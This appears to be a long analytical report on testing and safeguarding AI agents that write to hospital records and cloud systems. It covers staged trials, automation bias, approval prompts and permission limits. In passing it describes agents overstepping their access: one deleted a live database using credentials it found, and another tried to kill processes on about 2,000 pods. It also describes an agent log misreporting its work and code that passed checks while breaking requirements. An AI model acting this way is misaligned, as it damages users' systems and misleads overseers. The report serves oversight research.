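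A widely used agent should meet a stricter standard than the average doctor, at least for errors that are severe and hard to see. Doctors also share errors, through common training, guidelines and order templates, and an agent's shared errors are easier to fix if somebody notices them. Once one hospital reports an error, the vendor can correct every copy within days, whereas nobody can retrain a hundred doctors that fast. But identical agents are worse when nobody questions a plausible wrong dose, because no other hospital is doing it differently and getting better results. An update can also introduce a new error at every site overnight.

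People also notice things that are missing from the structured data an agent reads. A nurse who brings a potassium tablet may see that the patient is too drowsy to swallow it, and a doctor may remember that the family mentioned a new drug. Hospitals have also built their checks around human slips, such as picking the wrong name from a list. An agent that receives the patient's number in its instructions is less likely to make that slip, but it may misread a conditional order that a colleague would have understood. An agent can also check every opioid order for a matching naloxone order at three in the morning without getting tired. Error rates alone can't show whether the strengths of people or agents are better for patients, and this is where Ranji's call to compare clinical outcomes is most persuasive.

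Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent makes the mistake. A doctor who prescribes a lethal dose can be sued and lose their license. After an agent's error, the hospital, the vendor, the model's developer and the clinician who signed the order can all blame one another, as the parties involved did after the PocketOS deletion. Axios reports that liability for AI errors remains largely unaddressed.

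Utah agreed by contract not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to safety and privacy terms, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*. The state's medical licensing board asked for the program to be suspended. Utah's AI office replied that a physician reviews every recommendation in the first phase, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. That is a fair answer for now, but it doesn't settle who will be responsible once physicians stop reviewing every recommendation.

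Doctronic points to a malpractice policy covering its AI, which it says holds the system to the same legal standards as a doctor, and says the system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time (Fortune, 2026). Whyte replied that even a small error rate can do real harm at scale. That is true, but it is equally true of the doctors who would otherwise renew the prescriptions. Insurance can compensate an injured patient, and an insurer that expects to pay has a reason to demand good data on errors. But neither insurance nor a higher benchmark score establishes who must investigate a bad renewal or who may order the agent to stop. A hospital can settle those questions in its contract before the agent goes live.

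## Trials between the benchmark and full write access

An agent that does well on a benchmark can go through several more trials before anyone lets it write to a live system unattended. In a staged deployment, a hospital or cloud company widens the agent's permissions in steps, taking each one only if the results of the last were good enough. One reasonable sequence has six steps.

| Step | Premise it mainly checks | Start when | Stop when |
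|---|---|---|---|
| Local tests on the institution's own records, or on a copy of its infrastructure | The test resembles the live system | Staff have written down what counts as correct work | The agent scores below the level they set in advance |
| Injected faults and missing data | The test resembles the live system on a bad day | The agent passes the local tests | The agent invents a missing value, or reports success after a failed write |
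| Silent trial on real cases | The measured rate will hold | The agent stops safely when data or tools fail | Harmful proposals exceed the agreed limit |
| Drafts that a person signs | The remaining failures are tolerable | The silent trial ends within its limit | Signers let harmful drafts through |
| Reversible writes on a small share of cases | The grader passes only correct work | Audits of signed drafts are clean and staff have rehearsed undoing each action | A write does severe harm, or staff can't undo it in time |
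| Wider use | The agent deployed is the agent tested | Live writes match the earlier results over an agreed number of cases | Errors rise, or someone changes the model, prompt or tools without a retest |

Only live writes show whether work that passed was correct, so the grader is not properly tested until late in the sequence. Before then, staff are judging proposals or changes to a copy. If an agent fails a step, its developers can fix it and try again, but the fixed agent is a different agent and should repeat the earlier steps too.

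### Local records and missing data

Stanford's hospital system offers a good example of local testing. Its tool ChatEHR gives a language model a patient's record so that clinicians can ask questions about it or run fixed tasks. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, describe building a separate test set for each fixed task, from real records and answers that clinicians have agreed on. In the first two pilots, about two-thirds of the summaries written for an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, but only one in eight of the shift summaries written for nurses. A general benchmark for summarizing charts could easily have missed that difference. (The clinic pilot covered only 29 patients, so the two-thirds is rough.)

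A cloud company can do the same with its past incidents by rebuilding the faulty configuration on a copy of its current infrastructure and seeing whether the agent can repair it. The copy has to be recent, or the agent will be tested on services that engineers have since replaced.

Local data also have unplanned gaps. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant inside the Epic record system at a Belgian university hospital. One physician noticed that it seemed unable to see pathology reports, and the cause was faulty indexing in the hospital's FHIR data. A doctor reading a summary may notice that a biopsy report is missing, but an agent that writes orders might treat its absence as evidence that the patient has no cancer.

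Testers can create such gaps on purpose. They can delete a patient's kidney results, serve the agent last month's medication list, or cut the connection just after the server has stored an order. In a cloud test, they can delay the metrics by ten minutes or withdraw access to the logs halfway through a repair. The agent should notice the gap and stop, and a grader for this step should count stopping as a pass.

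In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make access to a patient's existing health record a condition of Doctronic's prescription renewals, a requirement the live program evidently did not start with. A test could inform that decision by running the system on the same patients with and without their charts and counting how often the chart changes the answer.

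### How many silent cases are enough

In a silent trial, the agent works on real cases, but the harness saves its orders instead of sending them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of language models that grade medical text, suggests a silent phase as an intermediate step before broader clinical use. The agent should see the record as it stood when the clinician made the decision, because an hour later the chart may contain the clinician's own order, which the agent could copy.

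Suppose a hospital wants to detect harmful writes that occur once in 1,000 orders. By the same arithmetic as for clean benchmark runs, it needs 2,995 independent cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. This assumes that reviewers recognize every harmful write. If they recognize only 80%, the detectable rate falls to 0.8 per 1,000 orders, and the hospital needs 3,744 cases.

Requiring a trial with no harmful orders would reject most good agents. If the limit is 1 harmful order in 1,000 cases, an agent that writes only 1 in 2,000 has just a 22% chance of completing 2,995 cases without one. A larger trial could allow a few harmful orders. If the hospital ran 19,500 cases and accepted up to 12 harmful orders, an agent at the limit would pass about 5% of the time, and the better agent about 81% of the time.

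A hospital that handles 5,000 orders a day produces 19,500 in just under four days. Most of the work is in reviewing them, which takes 650 hours at two minutes each. Reviewers could instead look only at cases where the agent and the clinician disagreed, which would take 65 hours if they disagree on a tenth of orders. Reviewers would also need to check a random sample of the agreements, because the agent and the clinician can both be wrong. The trial should run for several weeks even if four days would supply enough orders, or it will miss the night shifts, the new junior doctors and the drugs that come up once a month.

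Cloud incidents are much rarer. A company with 100 outages a month would need two and a half years to collect 2,995 of them, so it has to get most of its data from injected faults or from a vendor that can pool silent results from many customers.

In both settings, a silent trial is a fair test of only the agent's first proposed write. The live system then follows what the clinician or engineer did instead, so anything the agent does after that is hard to interpret. For example, it may go on investigating an outage that somebody else is already fixing.

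Before a silent trial starts, reviewers should agree on when to tell the doctor that the agent disagrees. In some disagreements, the agent will be right and the doctor will be about to harm the patient, and no trial design justifies withholding the warning.

### Signed drafts, then a few real writes

In the next step, people see the agent's work. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025), a survey, describes supervised agents that prepare orders, messages and referrals and queue them for a clinician's independent review. It predicts that later systems could carry out pre-approved, low-risk steps on their own under explicit policies and tight access controls. Each type of action would then need its own permission, which seems right. For example, an agent might be allowed to send referrals years before it is allowed to order insulin.

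Hospitals can easily count how often signers edit a draft, but a low edit rate is weak evidence that the drafts are good. In a pilot on 100 admissions at NYU Langone, residents edited AI-written hospital summaries less than physician-written ones, yet senior doctors flagged more inaccuracies in the AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. So before an agent moves on from this step, someone other than the signer should audit a sample of the signed drafts.

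Utah's program comes closest to a public example of the later steps. TechTarget reports that the system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, and ACDIS adds that it may not start a new prescription, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The first phase amounts to signed drafts because renewals are reviewed in real time. Live writes begin only in the second phase, when physicians review renewals afterwards. Healthesystems reports that pharmacists can see which renewals came from the AI and can refer any of them to a physician. It also reports that Doctronic must report its requests, approvals and denials to the state every month during the first phase.

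Over the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare, though other accounts give a higher figure. The 91% figure is well below the rate Doctronic advertises, but the sample was small and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. A disagreement is also not necessarily an error, since one careful doctor may want a blood test that another would skip. But if physicians object to one recommendation in eleven, the state should know why before the system starts renewing prescriptions without prior review.

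For the first unattended writes, a hospital could pick actions that take effect after a delay, such as a routine referral that sits in a queue overnight. A cloud company could start by letting the agent add copies of an overloaded service, which engineers can reverse in seconds. Both should assign cases to the agent at random. If staff choose the cases, they will tend to give it the easy ones, and its error rate will look better than theirs for that reason alone.

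### Clinical trials and gradual releases

Medical researchers usually try a new treatment on a few patients first, mainly to look for harm, and then run a randomized trial to measure benefit. Two reporting guidelines adapt this approach to AI. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers early, small-scale use of decision-support tools in live care, and its reporting items include how people used the tool, its errors, and any harms. CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomized trials. Its items include the exact version of the system, how researchers handled poor or missing input, and an analysis of the system's errors. Neither guideline sets a pass mark. DECIDE-AI is also designed for systems whose output goes through a clinician before it affects the patient, so researchers testing an agent with write access would have to report more, such as which actions it could take and how staff could stop it.

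The order of the early steps matters when vendors are in a hurry. Hughes quotes a live study of AI discharge summaries that criticizes technology assessments for usually putting safety second to efficacy and calls for the reverse.

Cloud engineers use canary releases, in which they send perhaps 1% of traffic to a new version of a program and compare its errors and response times with those of the old version. If the new version does worse than an agreed limit, software moves the traffic back automatically. If it does well, its share of traffic rises in stages to 100%, often within a day.

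A company can use canary tests for an agent in two ways, and it probably needs both. It can give a new version of the agent a small share of incidents, which limits the harm if that version is bad. It can also make the agent try each repair on one machine before the rest, which limits the harm when a good agent makes a bad repair. Neither helps much with a single database that every service shares, because the agent can't try a repair on a small part of it first.

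Hospitals could adopt the automatic stop. Their software already logs orders that someone cancels soon after they are placed. If clinicians and pharmacists started canceling the agent's orders at twice the usual rate, the software could suspend the agent's write access within the hour, without waiting for a committee to meet.

Cloud companies could borrow the practice of choosing the outcome in advance, having someone independent judge it, and tracking it long enough to catch later failures. A canary dashboard measures errors and delays over minutes or hours, so it would show no problem with a repair that left the database open to unauthorized users, or one that failed again the next night.

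Rollback is the part of a canary release that hospitals can't borrow. It works in software because the old version still exists and can take the next request, although any data the bad release wrote stays written. Canceling a drug order changes the chart, but it doesn't remove the drug from a patient who has swallowed it. By then, a nurse may have recorded the dose and another doctor may have adjusted a second drug to suit it.

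Decisions can become hard to reverse before the patient takes any medication. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, tested an advice tool at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. An early design checked the clinician's plan when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. This was too late, because the clinician had often already explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to retract. The team changed the tool to run the check whenever the clinician finishes a field in the record.

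Harm to patients also shows up too slowly and too rarely for an automatic rollback to catch. If an agent handles 1% of 5,000 daily orders and one in 1,000 of those is harmful, the hospital should expect one harmful order every 20 days, and the patient may not fall ill until days later. When a hospital stops an agent, it therefore also has to review every order the agent wrote and call the patients who may be at risk.

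### What the live studies measured

Almost none of the published hospital studies tested write actions. The largest group of them concerns tools that summarize charts or answer questions.

The Belgian assistant, which runs an open-weight Chinese model on the hospital's own server, is typical. Of the 28 physicians in the pilot, 18 used it daily and 5 gave up after trying it. Griot and colleagues studied adoption and collected no patient outcomes, so the later growth to 1,028 users shows that staff found the tool useful enough to keep using, but not that patients did better.

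The assistant's users reported only one hallucination during the pilot, but they rated just 47 of 815 eligible responses (5.8%), split almost evenly between approval and complaint. At Stanford, too, only about 5% of ChatEHR's users give feedback. Complaints are therefore a poor basis for deciding when to halt wider use, and a hospital has to sample the tool's work and check it directly. Shah and colleagues used an automated method to check a tenth of ChatEHR's conversations and estimated 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 0.73 were invented and 1.60 contradicted the record.

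An August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues examined Epic's built-in chart summaries in a seven-hospital system. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that the tool used an average of 5.8% of the available notes, and that an automated detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 stated facts as hallucinations. When the tool summarized the same chart twice, the two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs.

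The true rate could be a few points above or below 11.79%, because the team validated the detector on only five summaries, where its results differed from physicians' judgments on about 9 of 295 facts. Ignoring most notes may be harmless, because charts contain a lot of copied text. The inconsistency is harder to excuse and would be a serious problem in an agent that acted on its own summaries.

The strongest evidence comes from Penda Health. Its tool, AI Consult, reads what a clinician enters during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red signal but still make every decision. Before the main studies, Penda audited 100 random cases from the first version and found no harmful advice. This was a sensible early check, but it could have missed harm in about 3% of cases. Korom and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, then compared clinicians with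 and without a later version of the tool, which uses an OpenAI model. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports the subsequent randomized trial, which Ranji cites against relying on process measures. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes it as one of the first to test generative AI on patient outcomes. The researchers randomized 103 clinicians and counted treatment failures within 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, favoring the tool,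 but the 95% interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the tool may have had no effect.

The researchers judged the tool safe, which seems fair for a tool that only gives advice, but it would be a mistake to extend that verdict to an agent that carries out its own advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. An agent with write access would have followed all of the tool's advice, whereas the clinicians followed it in full only 19.5% of the time, which protected some patients from bad advice and presumably deprived others of good advice.

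A configuration error in the trial also gave some clinicians in the control group access to AI Consult. The team caught it quickly, and the misplaced advice did little damage. The same error with an agent that has write access would let it place orders for patients nobody had assigned to it.

| Source | What the tool produced | Design and size | Write actions by the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Griot and colleagues | Answers, summaries, draft text | 28 physicians for a month, then 1,028 users over five months, no control group | None |
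| Shah and colleagues | Answers, summaries, flagged patients | 15 users, then 150, then an offer to about 7,000, no control group | No orders |
| Yesil Science | Chart summaries | 706 summaries from 445 hospital encounters | None |
| Korom and colleagues | Advice | 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, with a comparison group | None |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Advice | Randomized trial, 9,691 patients at 16 clinics | None |
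| Fierce Healthcare | Prescription renewals | First phase of the Utah program, no control group | Only after a physician's approval |

*AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (epocrates, 2026) reports on another study, in which AI drafted notes for physicians to sign. Across 384 discharges, physicians used AI-written text in 57% of their final notes.

Cloud agents do write to live systems, but their makers have published less about the results. Microsoft reports a total of mitigated incidents without a control group, and Google describes its checks, but neither account includes a failure rate. There appears to be no public randomized comparison of live incidents handled with and without an agent.

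This gap is strange because such a trial would be far easier to run in the cloud than in a clinic. With its customers' agreement, a large vendor could randomly assign incoming alerts to an agent or an engineer and record the time to recovery, the repairs that failed within a week and any damage. About 1,100 incidents in each group would be enough, the same number as for comparing two versions of an agent. Microsoft's agents have already handled many times that number.

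### When the model changes before the trial ends

Developers of these agents can object that the whole sequence is too slow. The Penda trial, for example, tested GPT-4o on patients who enrolled between April and July 2025, and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026, when the model was several generations old. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a benchmark for a moment in time. A hospital that waits for such trials will always use an outdated agent, and its patients may suffer errors that a newer one would have avoided.

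Most of that delay came after the trial, though. Enrollment took 12 weeks and follow-up another two. Analysis, writing and peer review took the other ten months, and a hospital deciding about its own agent doesn't have to wait for a journal.

The later rounds also take much less work than the first. Once a hospital has built its local test sets, it can run them on a new model in a day, and Stanford does this whenever a model behind one of its fixed tasks changes. The Belgian hospital tests a new model on a medical exam and its own standard tasks, then gives it to a group of volunteer physicians for a fixed period. It then releases the model to everyone or rejects it, depending on their feedback. A hospital that ran a silent trial permanently could start testing a new version on real cases the day it comes out, while the old one stays in use.

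Some lessons from a trial also remain useful after the model is replaced. Penda found that advice has to arrive before the clinician talks to the patient, and its testers found a fault in which acknowledging one red alert could set off another, and then another. Both problems could have occurred with any model, and a better one would not have fixed them.

These replies work for common errors but not for rare ones. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in events such as deaths and hospital admissions. At their own enrollment rate, that would take almost two and a half years. No hospital can repeat such a trial for each new model, and a silent trial can't replace it, because nobody carries out the agent's orders and so they can't affect patients' health. A hospital will therefore have to give an agent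 its permissions without knowing how often the rarest and worst failures occur, and limit in advance how much damage a single write can do.

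## Human approval, limited permissions and the ability to undo

A vendor whose agent still makes mistakes can point out that a person will check its work. If that person catches most of the errors, a hospital could safely use a fairly unreliable agent. Limiting what the agent can access and making its actions reversible add protection that doesn't rely on anyone paying attention.

### Before, during or after the action

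One safeguard is for the agent to propose each order or command and wait for a person to approve it. This can prevent irreversible harm, but it is slow. If each approval takes 30 seconds, a hospital that sends 5,000 orders a day through its agent would need about 42 hours of staff time a day to approve them.

With live supervision, the agent acts without asking for approval while a person watches and can stop it. This suits slow work, such as moving customers' traffic to other machines over an hour. It would not have saved the PocketOS database, which an agent deleted in seconds. Roberts and Kowalczyk point out that an agent's steps happen faster than anyone can watch.

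Staff can review some or all of the agent's work after it is finished. This never delays an urgent repair, but it suits only actions where any harm would be slow and reversible, such as a routine referral.

A person can also approve a plan once and let the agent carry out the steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this as one alternative to having a person approve every action, a practice it describes as already under strain. Perplexity and Anthropic, which both sell agents, have warned that users get used to approval prompts and start approving without looking. Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

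### Why a better agent may not be much safer

The errors that get through are the ones the agent makes and the reviewer misses:

errors getting through = e × (1 − c)

Here e is the agent's error rate and c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches. If an agent gets 2% of orders wrong and the reviewer catches half of those errors, 1% of orders go through with an error. Multiplying that rate by the average harm of an uncaught error gives the expected harm per order.

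The formula misleads a buyer who treats c, the share of errors the reviewer catches, as fixed. Suppose a new version of the agent halves the error rate to 1%. If the reviewer still caught half the errors, 0.5% of orders would get through with an error. But suppose the reviewer, who now sees an error once in 100 orders instead of once in 50, gets used to approving and catches only 20%. Then 0.8% get through. At 5,000 orders a day, the hospital expected wrong orders to fall from 50 to 25, but they fall only to 40.

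A more accurate agent can do more harm if its reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors. For example, if the agent's error rate halves from 2% to 1% but the reviewer's catch rate falls from 80% to 50%, the rate of uncaught errors rises from 0.4% to 0.5%.

Reviewers can also catch a smaller share of errors because the remaining ones are harder to see. A stronger model stops writing garbled orders, which anyone would reject, but it may still choose a dose that is plausible but wrong.

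### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Researchers can plant errors in an AI's recommendations to measure how often doctors catch them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and they scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered recommendations.

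The 11.6-point drop is an average over six cases, three of which were the same for everyone, so the drop on the three altered cases was presumably about twice as large. No group worked without AI, so we can't tell from the trial whether the physicians would have done better alone.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared doctors' diagnoses with and without an AI's help. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients and could give up to three diagnoses for each. Their answers included the right diagnosis 74.6% of the time with the AI's help and 62.3% without it. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of cases.

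Doctors who couldn't see the suggestion also made the same mistake as the AI in 38.8% of cases. The 17-point difference could be due to chance. Doctors and AI tend to find the same cases hard, so a reviewer can miss an agent's error without deferring to the agent. A doctor will therefore probably catch fewer of the agent's errors than the doctor's general accuracy suggests.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Feedback doesn't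 reliably fix the problem either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians treatment results that contradicted an AI's classification of their patients, and the physicians struggled to learn from those results.

Giving physicians a second opinion on the model's advice may help more. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked with ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). Three other language models produced the ratings, so part of the improvement probably came from automatic checking.

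People review drafts much better when the drafts are plainly unfinished. According to the review *For the record*, clinicians who checked notes produced by speech recognition reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Nobody could sign drafts that bad without reading them. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed them, but the least experienced did not.

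A survey of clinicians, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, also suggests that the share of errors reviewers catch depends on their recent experience. Respondents said they verified about 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had seen errors checked more. As an agent improves, its users will see fewer errors and presumably trust it more, so they will probably check less.

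### Drug alerts that clinicians dismiss

For decades, hospitals have used prompts that make people stop and consider whether an order is safe. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* counted 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023 and found that clinicians overrode 98.9% of them, including 98.5% of those about life-threatening reactions. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* found that clinicians overrode 98% of 850,672 medication alerts in the same year.

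Overriding an alert can be the right decision, because most alerts are false alarms. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical center where staff received 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which reviewers later judged clinically insignificant. The center withdrew the system and redesigned it with three-quarters fewer alerts, which clinicians accepted more readily. When false alarms are frequent, people also dismiss the few alerts that matter.

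Clinicians do respond to a rare, specific alert. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning that appears only when a patient's genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted it in 1,479 of 2,361 cases (63%). They accepted it only 40% of the time when the patient had taken such a drug before, though some of their overrides in these cases were probably sensible.

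An agent's approval prompts will probably resemble the allergy alerts more than the genetic ones. If the agent is right 98% of the time, 49 of every 50 prompts interrupt someone to approve an action that was already correct.

### People who approve an agent's commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment on approvals. The company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 143 times (13.6%). They caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

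An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. The comparison favors a feature that Anthropic was promoting, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own systems. An engineer guarding a real database would probably be more careful, but an increase from 5% to 95% is hard to believe.

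In ordinary use, developers approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. These figures suggest that people read the plans, though they may reject them out of taste rather than because they spotted a danger. Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which is sound advice but relies on the kind of checking that failed in the experiment.

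Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied subtler errors. They asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent, which sometimes wrote code that passed the automatic checks but broke a requirement. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%), although they had been told that the checks covered only basic functions. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference.

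Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but 1 of 11 when it had completed one task correctly since that failure. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is not a precise estimate, but the comparison is the most direct evidence that reviewers catch a smaller share of defects when the agent does well.

Better displays may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people checking a web-browsing agent's work. In the first, one participant's order was wrong because they believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a shopping cart when there were only two. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it but were not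 meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

Many people stop reviewing what agents do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with users' files, and user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect, as when a user approves a script without seeing its contents.

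Asking for more approvals can make a system less safe if the reviewer's attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a mathematical model of a reviewer who tires, rather than a study of real reviewers. It is also difficult to choose which actions to send for approval. When reviewers labeled 125 agent actions as risky or not, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

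### Safeguards that do not depend on attention

One hospital's prescription-checking software was far more effective when it imposed a hard block than when it showed a reminder. It stopped 96.9% of the problem prescriptions it flagged at the mandatory level, 54.2% at the warning level and 1.0% at the reminder level, according to *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*. The levels cover different kinds of problem, so the type of alert doesn't explain the whole difference, but it must explain much of it.

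Agents can have hard limits too. Most of them reduce the harm an uncaught error can do, whatever the reviewer's catch rate.

| Safeguard | What it would have changed | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Access only to named records or services | The PocketOS agent could not have deleted the live database while working on the test copy. | The agent can't follow a fault into a neighboring service. |
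| Separate credentials for the agent | If press reports are right, Amazon's Kiro would not have had an engineer's full permissions during the Cost Explorer outage. | Staff have to issue and renew credentials, and work stops when they expire. |
| Blocks on irreversible commands | The Replit and PocketOS databases would have survived. | A person has to carry out every legitimate deletion. |
| A limit on the number of changes | An agent at Anthropic tried to kill processes on about 2,000 pods. The classifier stopped it, but a limit of 20 would have contained the damage if the classifier had not. | A large but correct repair stops partway until someone raises the limit. |
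| Backups the agent can't reach | PocketOS could have restored its data sooner if it had held its own separate copy. | Storage costs money, and a restore loses any changes since the last backup. |
| Logs the agent can't alter | They would have prevented none of these incidents, but they could settle what Kiro did. | Clinical logs contain patient data that the hospital must also protect. |
| A tested way to stop the agent | It could cut short a series of bad orders, though not a deletion that takes seconds. | Stopping halfway through a repair can leave a system worse than before. |

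Giving an agent its own narrow credentials achieves little if the agent can also find and use someone else's, as the PocketOS agent did. Bettelheim reports that Sean Kelly, an emergency physician and executive at the security company Imprivata, suggests giving agents credentials that let them do one task for a limited time.

Hospitals can't block every irreversible action, because giving a patient a drug is irreversible. They can forbid the agent to order certain drugs, set a maximum dose, and hold its non-urgent orders for 15 minutes before they reach the pharmacy. A maximum dose would stop the 100 mEq of potassium that MedAgentBench's formula can produce, but the hospital would need another rule to stop an ordinary dose for a patient with failing kidneys. Each extra rule sends more correct orders back to the staff.

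The STRATUS experiment on AIOpsLab showed that the ability to undo makes an agent more useful as well as safer. But an undo function has to reverse all of an action's effects. In a hospital, that includes recalling any drug the pharmacy has already sent to the ward.

### What current products do by default

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has separate settings for who may use it and approve its actions, whether it needs approval before acting, and which resources it can access, according to Microsoft's *User roles*. The agent starts with read-only access. The customer has to grant write access, and Microsoft recommends starting with a single resource. The agent can't delete anything, and it can't change resources under a read-only lock. If it lacks a permission it needs, it requests an administrator's authorization for that one operation and does not keep the permission afterwards.

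The approval settings are less cautious. According to Microsoft, the agent overall defaults to review mode, but incident response plans and scheduled tasks default to autonomous mode. On the same page, Microsoft recommends review mode for production incidents, so a customer who grants write access and then creates a response plan without changing its setting will get autonomous mode instead of the recommended one.

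Microsoft also suggests watching the agent's proposed repairs for two to four weeks, then switching to autonomous mode for the types that staff consistently approve. Because people approve nearly everything, the customer should have the approved repairs audited independently before switching, as a hospital would with signed drafts.

Amazon's operations agent gained the ability to make changes on August 25, 2026, and AWS's *What's new* says this is off by default. Takayama (2026) describes how it works in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. The customer creates a role that sets the upper limit on the agent's permissions. For each change, an operator must approve the exact operation, and the agent receives temporary credentials for that operation only. The agent does not delete resources, even if the role allows it and the operator approves.

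AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), the ready-made role, permits almost everything outside nine identity and account services. The temporary credentials make this less alarming, but a customer who writes a narrower role has a second barrier if those credentials fail. AWS attributes every action to the operator who approved it and keeps a journal that nobody can alter.

Takayama's test also shows a drawback of such limits. Takayama cut an application off from its database by deleting a network rule. The agent investigated and proposed a plan that included restoring access, but it couldn't carry out the plan because that operation wasn't on Amazon's list of supported actions. An engineer would have had to make the repair by hand, which is reasonable at midday but more of a burden at night. In a second test, with a broken network route, the agent made the repair after one click of approval.

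Hospital record vendors appear to publish much less about such settings, so buyers of Epic's and Oracle's drafting assistants will have to ask what the default permissions are, whether the software limits the number of orders and how staff can stop it. Roberts and Kowalczyk want hospitals to control which tools an agent can call, which systems it can write to and when it must hand over to a person. They note that nearly every certified record system already keeps an audit log, but these logs need to record whole sequences of an agent's actions instead of single entries.

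### Testing the agent, reviewer and permissions together

A benchmark that tests the agent alone measures only e. The hospital or cloud company needs to know how much harm gets past the agent, its limits and its reviewers, so it should test all three together.

A hospital could run this test on a copy of its record system, using the permissions it plans to give the agent. The clinicians who will review the agent's work would take part, on shifts of normal length. The agent would propose orders for past cases, and the testers would add known errors of different severity. They would count the harmful orders that reached the copied record, the correct orders that reviewers or software rejected, and the minutes that staff spent. For comparison, another group of clinicians would handle the same cases without the agent.

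Planted errors should be about as rare as the agent's own errors. The physicians in the diagnostic trials received errors in half their cases, and reviewers who keep seeing errors are likely to stay more alert than they would on a ward. But making errors realistically rare requires a larger test. With one planted error per 100 orders, reviewers would have to check 10,000 orders to encounter 100 planted errors.

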